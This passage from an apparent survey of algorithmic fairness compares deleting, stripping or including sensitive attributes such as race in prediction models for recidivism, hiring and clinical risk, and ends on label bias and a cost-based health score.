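Changing the other inputs until they no longer contain information about the attribute is a stronger remedy than deletion. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, tried this when predicting whether people in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again within two years of release. When they only left out race, the distributions of predicted risk still differed greatly between races. They therefore adjusted each input according to a person's rank within their own race. For example, if a man's four previous arrests put him at the 70th percentile for his race, and the 70th percentile for everyone is three, the method changes his four to a three. The adjusted number of previous arrests then has the same distribution for every race.

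Inputs that are each unrelated to race can still reveal it together, so adjusting each one separately is not enough. Suppose two yes-or-no inputs always match in one group and always differ in the other. Each could be yes for half of each group, but the pair would identify everyone's group. Johndrow and Lum therefore adjust the inputs one after another, accounting for those already adjusted. The resulting predictions had nearly identical distributions across races and were only slightly less accurate. Johndrow and Lum consider equal distributions appropriate because arrests are a biased record of crime. They cite evidence that Black and white Americans use drugs at about the same rate, but police arrest Black drug users several times as often.

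In *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelling*, Aliverti, Lum and colleagues (2018) developed a faster method for data with very many inputs. It removes the part of each input that group membership predicts in a linear regression. They applied it to race in the Broward County data and to brain scans of 1,056 adults, where it removed differences between scanning machines.

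The cost is visible in the worked example from the previous section, where 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have X = 1. The simplest version of the method subtracts each group's average from X, and a regression on the adjusted input then gives these predictions:

| Group | X | True risk | Adjusted X | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.8 | 0.12 |
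| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.2 | 0.18 |

Both groups now have an average prediction of 0.20, so the gap is gone, including the part that came from X itself. But every prediction is off by 0.08, and the mean squared error is 0.0064, four times that of the blind model. Members of group 0 whose risk is 0.20 get the highest score, ahead of members of group 1 whose risk is 0.30. If the score decided who gets screened for a disease, this would be bad for group 1. But if the whole gap between the groups came from biased records, equal averages might be closer to the truth.

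Aliverti and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard useful information and underestimate the risk of re-arrest. They say it is hard to know how much of the racial difference in re-arrests comes from policing rather than behavior. The choice is easier with brain scans, because researchers rarely want a prediction to depend on which scanner was used. But if one hospital has both an unusual scanner and sicker patients, removing the scanner's traces may also remove information about disease.

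Stripping also requires the analyst to know each person's group, so it is not blind in the usual sense. In the table, two people with X = 1 get different scores because they belong to different groups. Aliverti and colleagues guarantee independence from the group only for models that are linear in the inputs. The example shows why. An adjusted value of 0.2 occurs only in group 1, so a decision tree, which can treat each value separately, could recover everyone's group from the adjusted input.

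### Blind models that must select groups equally

Some developers want equal selection rates for two groups but can't use group membership when making decisions. Several methods use the attribute during training to push the model towards equal rates, then withhold it at prediction. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods "disparate learning processes" and prove that they can never be more accurate than openly setting a separate threshold for each group, if both approaches select the same share of each group.

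Let p be the probability that someone would be a good hire, given all their inputs and their group. Hiring them is right with probability p and rejecting them is right with probability 1 − p, so hiring instead of rejecting changes the expected number of right decisions by 2p − 1. If the share of each group to be hired is fixed, the employer maximizes the expected number of right decisions by hiring the people with the highest p in each group, using a separate threshold for each group. Any other rule with the same shares hires someone with a lower p ahead of someone in the same group with a higher p. A blind model can therefore equal the best rule only by making the same decisions.

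If the inputs reveal the group completely, a flexible enough model can treat the groups differently without taking group membership as an input. Lipton and colleagues see no reason for the law to view such a model more favorably than one that uses group membership directly. They also warn that the methods for training such models give developers an incentive to add inputs that predict group membership but have nothing to do with the job.

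When a model is trained to equalize outcomes without seeing the group, and the other inputs reveal the group only partly, it favors people who resemble the disadvantaged group. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants whose past hiring depended only on experience. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, and women had longer hair on average. An ordinary model matched past decisions 96% of the time and hired women at 26% of the rate for men. A model trained to equalize hiring without seeing gender raised this to 105% by giving weight to hair length, but it matched only 74% of past decisions. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired some men with too little experience because their hair was long.

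The ordinary model in the example ignores hair because it had no bearing on past hiring, and an averaged model would ignore it too. Hair becomes useful only when a model has to equalize hiring without gender as an input, so the example is not an argument against plain deletion.

Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science. Admission rates for men and women had been almost equal, so they created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. They trained a blind model to reduce the gap. It newly rejected 43 applicants in the test data, including 5 women whose other inputs were more typical of men. The blind method could raise women's admission rate to at most 77.6% of men's. Separate thresholds for men and women reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and about 100% with a further accuracy loss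 of less than one percentage point.

The proof assumes that the employer knows the true probabilities, which small or unrepresentative data may not provide. It covers equal selection rates and equal false positive rates, but not every definition of fairness. It also doesn't help an employer who cannot legally use separate thresholds. If that employer uses a blind model with equal rates, the model may achieve them at the expense of some of the women it is meant to help.

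### What deletion did in four public programs

Plain deletion can have unpredictable effects in real programs. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, tested deletion on four models that direct limited help to people or places that need it. They measured fairness by comparing the share of true cases that a model found in each group. The original models all had disparities between 30% and 100%.

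| Program | Sensitive attribute | Number of inputs | Effect of deletion on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| School dropout, El Salvador | Age relative to grade | 220 | Somewhat better |
| Crowdfunding for US classrooms | Poverty level | 319 | Somewhat better |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Median income | 1,657 | None |
| Mental health outreach to former inmates, Kansas | Race | 3,465 | Somewhat worse |

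Deleting the attribute did not fully remove the disparity in any program. In the dropout model, it also moderately reduced precision, the share of selected students who actually dropped out. Setting a separate threshold for each group consistently removed the disparities without appreciably reducing accuracy.

Deletion helped in the two programs with hundreds of inputs and failed in the two with thousands. This fits redundant encoding, because more inputs give a model more ways to reconstruct the attribute. But four programs are too few to establish a pattern, especially since each has a different sensitive attribute. Redundancy also can't explain why deletion made the mental health model less fair. Lamba and colleagues suggest that access to the attribute can help a model learn patterns specific to the disadvantaged group. Race is the sensitive attribute only in the mental health program,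 so the comparison is weak evidence about deleting race in general.

### A defense of blind models

Many different models can be about equally accurate, which researchers call model multiplicity. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, use this fact to defend deletion. They argue that when two models are about equally accurate, the one that doesn't use the sensitive attribute is sometimes fairer, meaning that its rate of favorable predictions differs less between groups.

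The arithmetic in Lipton and colleagues' proof helps explain how this can happen. Changing the prediction for someone with a probability p of 50% doesn't affect expected accuracy, since 2p − 1 is zero. At 55%, the change lowers the expected number of correct predictions by only 0.1. Two models can therefore give different predictions for many people near the threshold and still have almost the same accuracy. If those people come mostly from one group, the gap between the groups can differ greatly from one model to the other.

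Logistic regression, a common method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, can predict a larger gap between groups than the data contain. It usually adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for group membership. An amount that raises one person's probability from 90% to 95% raises another's from 50% to 68%, so the attribute matters most near a 50% threshold. Höltgen and Oliver show this with New York census data, predicting who earns at least $50,000 a year from education and sex. The model that used sex predicted a high income only for men with at least an associate's degree and women with at least a master's degree, or 48% of men and 21% of women. Without sex, the figures were 39% and 45%, and accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 69.9%.

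They then compared blind and aware models on two large sets of US census data and on records of Swiss job seekers, using logistic regression and a more flexible method based on decision trees. Deletion never reduced accuracy by as much as 1%, and sometimes increased it. It reduced the gap in favorable predictions by 15% to 80%, and by about 20% for race in the census data. These models had at most 29 inputs, far fewer than the mental health model in Kansas or Facebook's tool, which may be why deletion had such a clear effect.

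Höltgen and Oliver also used the Swiss records to approximate a controversial Austrian system that would deny costly job training to people with a very low predicted chance of finding work. With gender as an input, the tree-based model put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in this group. Without gender, it put 6.1% of women and 4.5% of men there, and it separated people who found work from those who didn't almost as well, scoring 0.697 instead of 0.700. This is a good argument for leaving gender out if the women near the cut-off would benefit from training. As with the US program for unemployed people, neither model measures whether they would.

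The evidence is weaker for decisions where people need an accurate estimate of their risk. Most of these results are for accuracy at a threshold of 50%. Very few people in the diabetes survey have a risk that high, so blind and aware models would both predict "no diabetes" for nearly everyone and look equally accurate, even though they recommend tests for different patients at the 1.5% threshold. The lung cancer example also showed that a smaller gap between groups is not always an improvement. Höltgen and Oliver advise developers to examine both versions where possible, without recommending deletion by default. They accept that the benefits of using the attribute may outweigh the harms in some health settings.

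## When including the attribute helps the group it describes

At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity, according to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026). Medical societies have removed it from several in recent years, but two societies refused to remove race from calculators for chest surgery and for fractures caused by osteoporosis, because doing so would have reduced accuracy too much for underserved groups.

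Deleting a sensitive attribute can make predictions less accurate for a group if its members have a different risk from other people with the same recorded inputs, or if their records are less reliable. A model that includes the attribute can correct for both differences, but each correction needs a different kind of term.

### Different risks at the same inputs

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that the diabetes score using only age and BMI underestimates risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimates it for White patients. At a testing threshold of 1.5%, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a test they should expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients get one they should expect to do more harm than good.

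With two groups, the size of each group's error follows from the formula for the blind prediction:

E[Y|X,A=1] − E[Y|X] = P(A=0|X) · (E[Y|X,A=1] − E[Y|X,A=0])

The blind model's error for group 1 is the difference in risk between the groups, multiplied by the other group's share of people with the same inputs. Suppose that 10% of the people with a certain age and BMI belong to group 1 and have a risk of 3%, while the other 90% have a risk of 1%. The blind prediction is 1.2%, which is 1.8 percentage points too low for group 1 but only 0.2 points too high for everyone else. Small groups therefore have the most to gain from an aware model, provided the data include enough of their members to estimate their risk.

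In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model performance*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing race and ethnicity from a model that helps women decide how often to have a mammogram and whether to add other scans. They used data on about 3.3 million mammograms from 931,186 US women. Among women screened every year, advanced cancers were about twice as common in Black women as in White women. The model refitted without race and ethnicity predicted only 61% of the actual number of advanced cancers in Black women, and 128% of the actual number in Asian women.

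The model flags roughly the quarter of women with the highest predicted risk. Among women who went on to have advanced cancer, including race and ethnicity raised the share flagged from 47.5% to 75.3% for Black women and from 6.1% to 16.7% for Asian women. Both versions flag about the same number of women, so the version without race and ethnicity flags other women in place of some Black women, and some of those others also develop advanced cancer. The total number of cancers flagged therefore probably changes much less than the share for Black women. Flagging also has a downside, since most of the women flagged will never have advanced cancer, and Kerlikowske and colleagues did not measure the harm from extra scans.

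The version with race predicted exactly the right number of cancers in every group, but this is weak evidence in its favor, because a logistic regression with a term for each group automatically matches each group's average in the data used to fit it. The large error without race is more informative.

The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of accuracy, barely reflects this error. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who develops the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Among Black women, the AUC was 0.653 with race and ethnicity in the model and 0.656 without. Adding the same amount to every Black woman's score changes how they rank against other women but not how they rank against each other. A developer who compared only the AUC within each group would wrongly conclude that deleting race and ethnicity made no difference to Black women.

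### Records that are less reliable for one group

Unreliable records cause a different pattern of errors. Suppose two groups are the same size, and half the people in each have a certain risk factor. In both groups, the risk of disease is 30% for people with the factor and 10% for people without it. Clinics record the factor correctly for everyone in group 0 but incorrectly for a quarter of group 1, missing it in some people who have it and recording it for some who don't.

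| Group | Risk factor on record | Actual rate of disease | Blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 30% | 27.5% |
| 0 | No | 10% | 12.5% |
| 1 | Yes | 25% | 27.5% |
| 1 | No | 15% | 12.5% |

The blind model correctly predicts an average of 20% for each group, but it puts too much weight on the records of group 1 and too little on those of group 0. If the threshold for recommending a test is 14%, the model doesn't recommend one to members of group 1 with no risk factor on record, even though their actual rate is 15%.

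Adding a single term for group membership would not help here, because it would raise or lower every member's score by the same amount and the averages are already right. The model needs an interaction term, which lets the weight on the risk factor differ between groups. Even then, it can't recover what the clinics failed to record. A member of group 1 whose risk factor went unrecorded would get a score of 15% against a true risk of 30%, and better records would help these patients more than a better model. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, a theoretical paper from 2019, shows that noise in the inputs can cause unequal errors between groups even with unlimited data.

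In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) looked for this problem in predictions of colorectal cancer. They followed 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, mostly recruited from community health centers in the southeastern United States. About 69% were Black and the rest were White. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of the disease (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%). Yet a slightly higher share of Black participants developed the cancer within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%).

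The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Among White participants, the odds of cancer were 1.74 times as high for those with a family history as for those without (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.38). Among Black participants, the odds ratio was 0.98 (0.72 to 1.29), so family history did not help predict cancer.

Zink and colleagues then fitted two models that included standard risk factors such as age, sex, smoking and past screening. The blind model had one odds ratio for family history, 1.26, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. The aware model had a term for race and an interaction between race and family history. Compared with a White participant who reported no family history but was otherwise similar, it gives these odds of cancer:

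| | No family history reported | Family history reported |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Black participants | 1.38 | 1.40 |

A value of 1.80 means that the odds are 80% higher.

In the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the aware model raised the Black share from 66.1% to 74.4%. It placed about 54% of Black participants in that half instead of 48%, and about 41% of White participants instead of 55%. The AUC among Black participants rose only from 0.608 to 0.611. As with breast cancer, the model mainly shifted predicted risk for the whole group and hardly changed the order within it. An AUC near 0.61 is also low, so neither version is good at identifying the individuals who will get cancer.

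The shift in who gets flagged probably comes mostly from differences in risk, and less from data quality. Only about 6% of Black participants reported a family history. For the other 94%, the race term raises the odds by 38%. Zink and colleagues think this difference has several causes, including unequal screening, access to care and environment.

Underreporting alone also can't explain why family history didn't predict cancer among Black participants. Suppose that 8.4% of them had a family history, the same share as White participants reported, and that its true odds ratio was 1.74. Those who wrongly reported none would then make up less than 3% of everyone who reported none, which would lower the odds ratio only to about 1.7. For it to fall to 0.98, many of the family histories that Black participants did report would also have to be wrong, or there would have to be some other cause. Chance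 may have contributed, though a test of the difference between the two groups gave a p-value of 0.01.

Zink and colleagues repeated the analysis with other ways of coding family history and cancer, and with education, income and insurance as extra inputs. Family history still predicted cancer better for White participants. The difference seems real, but its cause is less certain than the paper's title suggests. An aware model can use the difference even if nobody knows the cause, but a clinic can't fix its records without knowing what is wrong with them.

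A smaller body of evidence supports the same conclusion. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race*, a study of cancers and high-risk polyps, fitted separate models for European Americans and African Americans. Family history had an odds ratio of 1.83 in the model for European Americans, but the procedure that chose the inputs left it out of the model for African Americans. In a model for everyone, race had an odds ratio of only 1.08, which was not distinguishable from no effect, so a developer who tried race only as a single term could have missed that the useful predictors differed between the groups. However, selection procedures can drop a useful input by chance, especially when a group is small.

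### Mixed results for cancer recurrence

An aware model can improve one measure for a group while making another worse. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer at a large health system in Southern California. Predictions of whose cancer will return could help doctors decide who needs intensive follow-up. The researchers compared a blind model with an aware one that let the effect of race and ethnicity vary with cancer stage.

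They used a threshold of 5%, which means that catching a recurrence is worth 20 times the cost of following one patient closely. The table gives the share of recurrences that each model missed, and the net benefit as a percentage of the most that any model could achieve:

| Group | Recurrence within 3 years | Missed, blind | Missed, aware | Net benefit, blind | Net benefit, aware | Net benefit, follow everyone |
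|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 62.7 | 60.4 | 50.5 |
| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 72.5 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 65.2 | 66.2 | 67.5 |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 65.7 | 67.5 | 62.3 |

Including race and ethnicity reduced missed recurrences in all three minority groups, and Khor and colleagues conclude that it made the predictions fairer. But it also led to more unnecessary follow-up in those groups. Among Black patients whose cancer did not return, the share above the threshold rose from 65.0% to 74.9%. The model that included race and ethnicity had a higher net benefit, a measure that counts both kinds of error, for Hispanic and Asian patients but a lower one for White and Black patients. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely would have been better than using either model.

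If both models estimated risks perfectly, the aware model could not have a lower net benefit for any group. It did here because the researchers had to estimate the extra terms from small groups. The 490 Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients had only about 60 recurrences, so the fall in missed cases from 10.0% to 1.6% is about five people. Khor and colleagues give no margins of error for net benefit, and the differences in the table may be due to chance.

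Adding interactions between race and every other input lowered the overall AUC from 0.75 to 0.73, and so did fitting a separate model for each group. Both of these more flexible approaches had the largest losses for minority patients. Separate models let each group have its own weight on every input, which is the ideal remedy for unreliable records, but groups of about 500 people were too small to estimate that many weights well.

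### Whether better predictions change care

A more accurate prediction helps a patient only if it changes a decision. In their study of three diseases, Coots and colleagues calculate the gain from a changed decision using the value of finding or preventing a case, which they set at 1, and the cost of intervening, c. A patient who has the disease gains 1 − c from the intervention, and a patient who doesn't loses c. For a patient with risk r, the expected gain is

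r(1 − c) − (1 − r)c = r − c

The gain is zero when r equals c, so c is also the threshold. Correcting a wrong decision therefore gains only the difference between the patient's risk and the threshold. The Asian patient with a diabetes risk of about 2% gains 0.02 − 0.015 = 0.005 from a test, or one two-hundredth of the value of finding a case. If each of the 14% of Asian patients who miss a useful test lost this much, the average loss across all Asian patients would be 0.0007, equivalent to the value of finding 7 cases per 10,000 patients.

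Coots and colleagues compared blind and aware predictions for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in US survey and trial data. The last two columns give net benefit per 10,000 people, where one unit is the value of one appropriate intervention before costs:

| Disease | Intervention | Threshold | Same decision from both models | Net benefit of blind model | Extra from aware model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
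| Heart disease | Statins | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | Preventive drugs | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | CT scan | 2% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The blind predictions were badly miscalibrated for some groups, yet at least 95% of people would get the same decision with or without the attribute. The rest had risks close to the threshold, so a different decision made little difference to them. The groups with the worst miscalibration gained the most from including the attribute (Black people for heart disease, Asian people for breast cancer and Hispanic people for lung cancer), but no group gained more than 17 per 10,000.

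A gain of 2.0 per 10,000 adults is small for each person, but across 10 million adults it is worth as much as 2,000 appropriate interventions with no downsides. Whether this gain justifies using race depends on the harm that doing so might cause, which the calculation leaves out.

The gains are much larger when a treatment is scarce. Coots and colleagues imagine that there are only enough statins for people with a risk above 12%, about a quarter of those eligible. Someone just above that line gains 0.12 − 0.075 = 0.045 from the drug, so missing out is a real loss. An aware model would improve net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, on top of roughly 533 from the blind model. Part of this improvement is a transfer, since a statin given to one patient can't go to another, but the transfer is to people with a higher risk. For breast cancer, the gains stay small even under scarcity.

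Statins are not scarce in practice, but other treatments have been. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states developed algorithms that included the sensitive attribute to allocate limited treatments. Coots and colleagues give the principle behind these algorithms as "equal treatment for equal risk".

These results assume that the aware models are correct. The researchers took existing aware scores as the true risks and derived the blind predictions from them, so the aware models could not do worse than the blind ones. Real aware models have errors, as the recurrence study shows, and their gains could be smaller or negative. The heart disease score has equations only for Black and White people, and doctors use the White equations for everyone else. These results therefore can't show what Asian or Hispanic patients would gain from a heart score fitted to their own data.

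These figures may overstate the gains from including race, because a developer who built a new blind model would probably add other inputs to replace some of the information in race. They could understate the gains if one group benefits more than others from early treatment. Coots and colleagues also warn that including race may make errors worse if the recorded outcomes are biased.

Their argument also affects how to interpret the breast cancer results. Deleting race caused the model to miss many more of the Black women who developed advanced cancer. But the cut-offs were percentiles of predicted risk, and Kerlikowske and colleagues did not establish the risk at which extra scans start to do more good than harm. If the cut-off is near that point, women who are no longer flagged lose little on average. They lose more if extra scans would benefit even women well below the cut-off.

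### When using the attribute makes predictions worse

A model that uses a sensitive attribute can be more accurate overall but less accurate for some of the groups the attribute describes. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) gives an example from 1,152 patients tested for sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. Adding age group and sex to a logistic regression reduced the overall error rate in the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%. For women under 30, the error rate fell from 38.1% to 26.8%. But it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Adding the attributes also made predictions less accurate for these last two groups in data held back for testing.

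One cause is that a simple model adds a fixed amount for each attribute, and the sum may be wrong for people who have both. Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate this with 101 invented patients. All 25 young men and all 25 older women have a disease, while the 24 young women and 27 older men are healthy. A blind model predicts "healthy" for everyone and makes 50 errors. An aware model can add points for being young and points for being female, which correctly classifies the young men and older women. But young women get both sets of points, so the model predicts disease for all 24. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but all the remaining errors affect young women, whom the blind model always classified correctly.

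With enough data, it helps to add an interaction for each combination of attributes or to train a separate model for each group. The recurrence study didn't have enough data, and the more flexible models did worse.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested several kinds of model on six clinical datasets. With logistic regression and one simple term per category, at least one group had a significantly higher error rate in four of the six datasets. Their standard for significance was lenient and would produce two or three false alarms if applied separately to all 28 groups. Some of the harm may therefore be noise, although a mistake for one group is hard to rule out for the same reason.

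The attributes in those datasets were age, sex and HIV status. In a separate test, the researchers used race and sex to predict deaths among 2,066 critically ill patients with kidney injury. The aware model was more accurate for Black women and for White patients of both sexes, but it raised the error rate by 2.7 percentage points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men in the "other" race category. Even within one racial group, including race can help women and harm men. Despite this improvement for Black women, the model still made wrong predictions for 55.5% of them, and a model trained only on Black women did far better.

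### Checking that each group gains

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose that a model should use a person's group only if the group gains from disclosing it. They call this "fair use" and set two conditions. Each group's predictions must be at least as accurate as those of a blind model, and no group should be able to get more accurate predictions by claiming to be a different group. In the kidney data, the second condition was not met for men in the "other" category, who would have received better predictions by reporting any other race.

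The check requires only one extra model, the blind one. If a group fails the check, the developer can give its members the blind predictions and keep the aware ones for everyone else. This still uses race, because race decides which model a patient gets, but it avoids making anyone's predictions worse because they shared their data.

Developers have to choose a measure for the check. Suriyakumar and colleagues used error rates, AUC and calibration, but any of these can mislead. The breast cancer study shows that AUC within a group can stay the same while the group's predicted risk falls by more than a third. For screening, it would be better to compare net benefit at the threshold doctors will use. The check is also unsuitable for loans or bail, as its designers acknowledge, because applicants and defendants may prefer an inaccurate prediction that favors them. And a group can pass even when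 both models perform badly for it, since the check only compares the models with each other.

A more serious difficulty is getting enough data. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, and every group has to gain. *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* (Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, 2022) proves that with 19 such attributes, nobody could reliably verify a gain in accuracy for every group, even with data on 8 billion people. Those people would be split into 524,288 groups of about 15,000 each. The proof covers the least favorable data, and stronger assumptions about the data could make verification easier.

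Few medical models use 19 sensitive attributes, but including even two can make predictions worse for some patients. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) predicted whether critical care patients would stay more than three days. They tested a model that used age and race and one that didn't on 13,337 cases, with two age groups and two race categories, White and non-White. Including age and race lowered the error rate by 0.26 percentage points overall. Predictions were slightly better for White patients but worse for non-White patients, by 2.2 points for those under 45. That group had only 696 cases, so the difference is about 15 patients.

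Cornelis and colleagues calculated that, in the least favorable case, any test for a gain of at least 0.2 points in every group would have more than a 40% chance of giving the wrong answer, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But when they predicted the length of stay in days, all four groups gained from the aware model, non-White patients gained the most, and the calculation showed no such obstacle to testing. Each patient provides more information in this case because the error is measured in days, not just as right or wrong.

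For the yes-or-no prediction, they suggest that a developer would probably keep the blind model. This is sensible when the possible gain is tiny and the attribute is sensitive or costly to collect, but it is a poor default when the blind model has a large, clearly measured error for one group. For example, the breast cancer model without race predicted only 61% of Black women's advanced cancers (confidence interval 53% to 70%). A developer doesn't need to prove that every other group would gain before trying to correct that error.

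## When the recorded outcome is biased and extra inputs do harm

The cancer models in the previous section learned from diagnosed cancers, which are a fairly good record of who had the disease. Many other models learn from worse records. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their data show only whom the police arrested. Health systems want to know who needs care, but often have better data on spending. This mismatch between the record and the real outcome is called label bias, and it means that an input can improve predictions of the record while making predictions of the real outcome worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows when this happens. The title refers to the common advice to give a model every available input, on the assumption that useless ones do no harm.

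### Two people with the same arrest record

Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but only one of them lives in a heavily policed area. Police there catch a larger share of offenses, so that person has probably committed fewer offenses than the other and, if past behavior is a guide, will commit fewer in future. But the same person is more likely to be arrested again, so a model that predicts arrests from past arrests and location gives them the higher risk score.

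In an invented example, two areas have 1,000 residents each. In each area, 200 people commit offenses every year and the other 800 never do. Each year, police arrest 60% of the offenders in area 1 and 20% of those in area 2, and they never arrest anyone innocent.

| Area | Arrested last year | People | Will offend this year | Will be arrested this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (heavily policed) | Yes | 120 | 100% | 60% |
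| 1 (heavily policed) | No | 880 | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| 2 | Yes | 40 | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | No | 960 | 16.7% | 3.3% |

Among people not arrested last year, those in area 1 are less likely to offend but more likely to be arrested. Suppose a mentoring program has 600 places for the people most likely to offend and fills them using a model trained on arrests. With or without location, the model first selects the 160 people arrested last year. The model with location gives the other 440 places to people in area 1, and the program reaches 200 of the 400 offenders. The model without location fills those places at random from everyone not arrested last year, and the program reaches about 217. A developer who checked both models against arrest data would prefer the one with location, because it finds 104 of the people arrested this year and the other finds about 99.

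Offending and policing are unrelated in this population, since 20% of people offend in each area. They become related only among people with the same record, because an arrest depends on both. Statisticians call a variable with two causes a collider. Once its value is fixed, evidence for one cause is evidence against the other. If someone has been arrested, heavy policing helps to explain the arrest, so there is less reason to infer frequent offending. If someone hasn't been arrested despite heavy policing, they probably didn't offend.

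### The sign condition

Let Y be the true outcome and Y′ the recorded one. X is the set of inputs that the developer will keep, and Z is the input in question. The simple model predicts E[Y′|X], and the fuller model predicts E[Y′|X,Z]. The theorem of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compares their mean squared errors, measured against the true outcome:

error of fuller model − error of simple model = G − 2C

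G = E[Var(Y′|X)] − E[Var(Y′|X,Z)]

C = E[Cov(E[Y′|X,Z], Y | X)]

G is how much Z improves predictions of the recorded outcome, and it can't be negative. C measures whether, among people with the same X, the fuller model gives higher predictions to those with higher true outcomes. If the record is accurate, C equals G, so the difference is −G and the extra input helps. If C is zero or negative, the fuller model is worse whenever Z changes its predictions.

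The corollary covers predictions of the form f(X) + cZ, where Z is a single input with a linear effect. The developer should leave Z out if, given X, its average relationship with the recorded outcome has the opposite sign from its average relationship with the true outcome. The same applies if Z affects the prediction but has no relationship with the true outcome.

The theorem also implies, more broadly, that including Z makes these linear predictions worse whenever its relationship with the true outcome is less than half as strong as its relationship with the recorded one. Suppose people in one area are 10 percentage points more likely to be re-arrested than others with the same record, but only 4 points more likely to reoffend. Including location makes the predicted difference in reoffending 6 points too large, while leaving it out makes the difference 4 points too small. Leaving location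 out is better here, even though it is positively related to both re-arrest and reoffending.

The 2023 preprint of *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel) proves that extra inputs help as usual if the recorded outcome differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the inputs. Errors in the inputs are a separate problem, which a model can sometimes reduce by using the sensitive input.

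The preprint also gives formulas for a more general version of the policing example, in which all quantities vary continuously and have a variance of 1. Policing and behavior each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, and past and future behavior have a covariance of 0.4 beyond anything due to neighborhood. If neighborhood has no effect on behavior, then given past arrests, neighborhood has a covariance of 0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future behavior. The fuller model then has a mean squared error of 1.14 for future behavior, compared with 0.98 for the simple model and 1.00 for predicting the average for everyone. Neighborhood's covariance with future behavior, given past arrests, turns positive once neighborhood affects behavior with a strength of about 0.09, but leaving neighborhood out still gives better predictions of behavior until that strength reaches about 0.38.

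### Felony arrests and simulated offending

To use the sign condition, a developer needs to know how an input relates to the true outcome, but usually doesn't. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried to work around this problem using records of 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic white people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models to predict re-arrest. The simple one used age and the number of past arrests. The other also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with an unusually high number of arrests.

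Nobody knows which of these people really committed new offenses, so the researchers simulated it. They set each person's probability of offending to

logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ)

where logit⁻¹ turns log-odds into a probability, Z is 1 for an arrest in a high-policing district and 0 otherwise, and ρ is an assumption about how people in those districts differ from others with the same age and record. For example, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending if Z is 0. If Z is 1 and ρ is −0.5, the chance is 31%.

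The simple model was better at distinguishing future offenders from others when ρ was negative, and the model with location was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. This result follows largely from the assumptions, so it is not evidence about real offending. A developer can still use it to identify which belief would justify using location, and then look for evidence about that belief.

Such evidence sometimes exists. The researchers cite work in Seattle that used surveys and observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, and found that concentrating police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people than for white people. Another study used mobile phone movement to measure speeding, and found that neighborhoods with the same rate of speeding received different numbers of tickets. Both suggest that location affects the record separately from behavior, but neither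 gives the value of ρ for felonies.

The same argument can apply to race. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behavior, a Black defendant may have committed fewer offenses than a white defendant with the same record, but still be more likely to be arrested again. Adding race to a model trained on arrests would make its predictions of crime worse. Deleting race would help, but a correlated input such as location could take on part of its weight through omitted-variable bias.

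### A health program that used spending to measure need

Label bias can also hurt a racial group when race is not an input. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for programs with extra nurses and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. The score predicts a patient's costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but does not use race.

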